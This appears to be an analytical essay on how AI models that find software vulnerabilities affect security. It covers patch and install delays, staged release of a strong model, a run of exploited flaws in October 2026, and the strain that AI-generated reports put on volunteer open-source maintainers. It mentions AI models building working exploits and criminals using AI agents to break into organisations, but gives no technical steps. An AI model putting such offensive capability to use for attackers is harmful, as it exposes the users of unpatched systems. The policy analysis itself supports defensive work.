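14 days to patch + 19 days to release + 90 days to install = 123 days

The steps after a flaw is reported take about four months. With a four-month lag, defenders would have had to find, check and report the flaw on the first day. With a seven-month lag, they would have about three months to do this. Systems could be protected in time from a flaw that Mythos Preview found in April and that went straight to an efficient maintainer, but probably not from one that waited until August for somebody to check it.

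Some software will take far longer to update. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the library, but each manufacturer still has to send the update to its devices, and some devices may never get it.

In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn draws a similar conclusion from the release of GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper version of Z.ai's model. According to jyn, defenders can now find and fix flaws faster than before, and deploying the fixes is the hard part.

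### Black October

In October 2026, soon after the open models caught up, there was a run of critical flaws and reported attacks that people began to call "Black October".

The most serious case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let someone without a password take control of a server. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found them. The PHP team released emergency patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the flaws had survived for years, and that AI helped researchers build working attacks and test the repairs.

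Many website operators, including government agencies, took their sites offline that day until they could install the patches. They did this as a precaution, so the outages don't show that anyone had broken in. But Simon and Roose (2026) report in *AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak* that news of the flaw had leaked while researchers were rushing to fix it, and that hackers were exploiting it by 24 October.

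Other problems followed within days. By 27 October, attackers were exploiting Node2Shell, a flaw in the compression software Brotli. The flaw affected Node.js, a widely used system for running web servers, and other programs (Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*). Lambert also lists a critical flaw in GitLab, where programmers store and share code, and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Not all of these incidents have a known link to AI.

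A case from the same month provides clearer evidence of attackers using AI. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI agents to break into systems and steal data, with a person approving the agents' steps. The criminals targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

The number of known flaws also rose sharply. According to *The Hackening Has Begun* (Kedrosky, 2026), written a week before the end of October, about 5.2% of all critical flaws ever reported became public that month, and roughly half became public in 2026. These figures count discoveries, though, and software becomes safer when researchers report and fix a flaw. The risk depends on how many people install the patch before attackers use the flaw.

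### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before the worst of it, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was just as capable, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. He expected more attacks, but he thought existing trends would speed up rather than risk suddenly reaching a new level.

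Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his view but is "nervous about it", and says he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for this, though he thinks it still suits people who, like him, already expected difficulties. He also gives more credit to those in AI safety who predicted instability without predicting disaster.

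Lambert still thinks that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, but an attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. Lambert's point is fair for a single exploit, but many criminals already know how to lure people to a web page, so that step may not delay them for long.

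A larger problem with his original argument is that defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for about five months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The quiet after that release, like the lack of a crisis that Saxe observed, may mean that the precautions were working. It can't show what would have happened if everyone had got such a model in April, when defenders had fixed almost nothing with its help.

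VulnCheck has identified 442 published flaws found by Anthropic's researchers and models, and it knows of attacks on only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attacks would also be rare if maintainers patched the flaws before attackers could find them.

Black October doesn't show that staged release failed, either. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model found the PHP2Shell flaw before attackers did. If that's right, defenders had a head start, then lost most of it because of a leak and the time it takes to update millions of servers. Even though staged release gives defenders a model months before attackers, their lead on a particular flaw can shrink to days once word gets out.

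Investigations of individual attacks would provide better evidence. If attackers mostly used open models to find flaws that defenders hadn't yet found, a longer delay before such models were released would have helped. If they mostly used flaws with patches that victims hadn't installed, faster updates would have helped more. The attacks on PHP2Shell seem closer to the second kind, but one case isn't enough to show which kind is more common.

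### Large firms and volunteers

A common objection to Project Glasswing is that it helps large firms most, while volunteers get more work. Business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about 23 a week of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says this is largely because businesses fix their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The businesses weren't using Mythos, the stronger model, so having people available to make repairs seems to matter more than having the strongest model.

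Anthropic chose partners partly by how many people an attack on their software could harm, and for most of the new partners it estimated that number at more than 100 million. Starting with them probably protects the most people per fix. But those firms build their products on open-source code, so they remain exposed until the volunteers who maintain that code have fixed its flaws.

One example of the extra work comes from curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of software. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because there are too many to handle privately. Its maintainers have given up some of the secrecy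 that coordinated vulnerability disclosure depends on.

The group that registers security flaws for many JavaScript projects paused all security work from 17 September to 6 October, following an earlier break by curl. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and needed the rest. No emergency came up, but a three-week pause would use up about a sixth of a four-month head start.

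Anthropic works with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort bug reports, and in August it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. The credits pay for the use of AI models, which can write and test patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

In October, the company also began offering free scans through a service introduced in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that sign up get reports without waiting for a person at Anthropic or an outside firm to review them, which removes one delay but leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to those that can keep up. The overloaded projects, which most need help,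 are therefore the least able to use it.

Better reports might help more than additional ones. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws that has reported 120 findings to 15 projects. Each finding was checked beforehand and sent with evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. He says the projects have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. His sample is tiny and may contain easier cases, and checking every finding limits how many he can send. But if maintainers' time is the scarcest resource, it makes sense to put more effort into each report before sending it, even if that means reporting fewer flaws before the head start ends.
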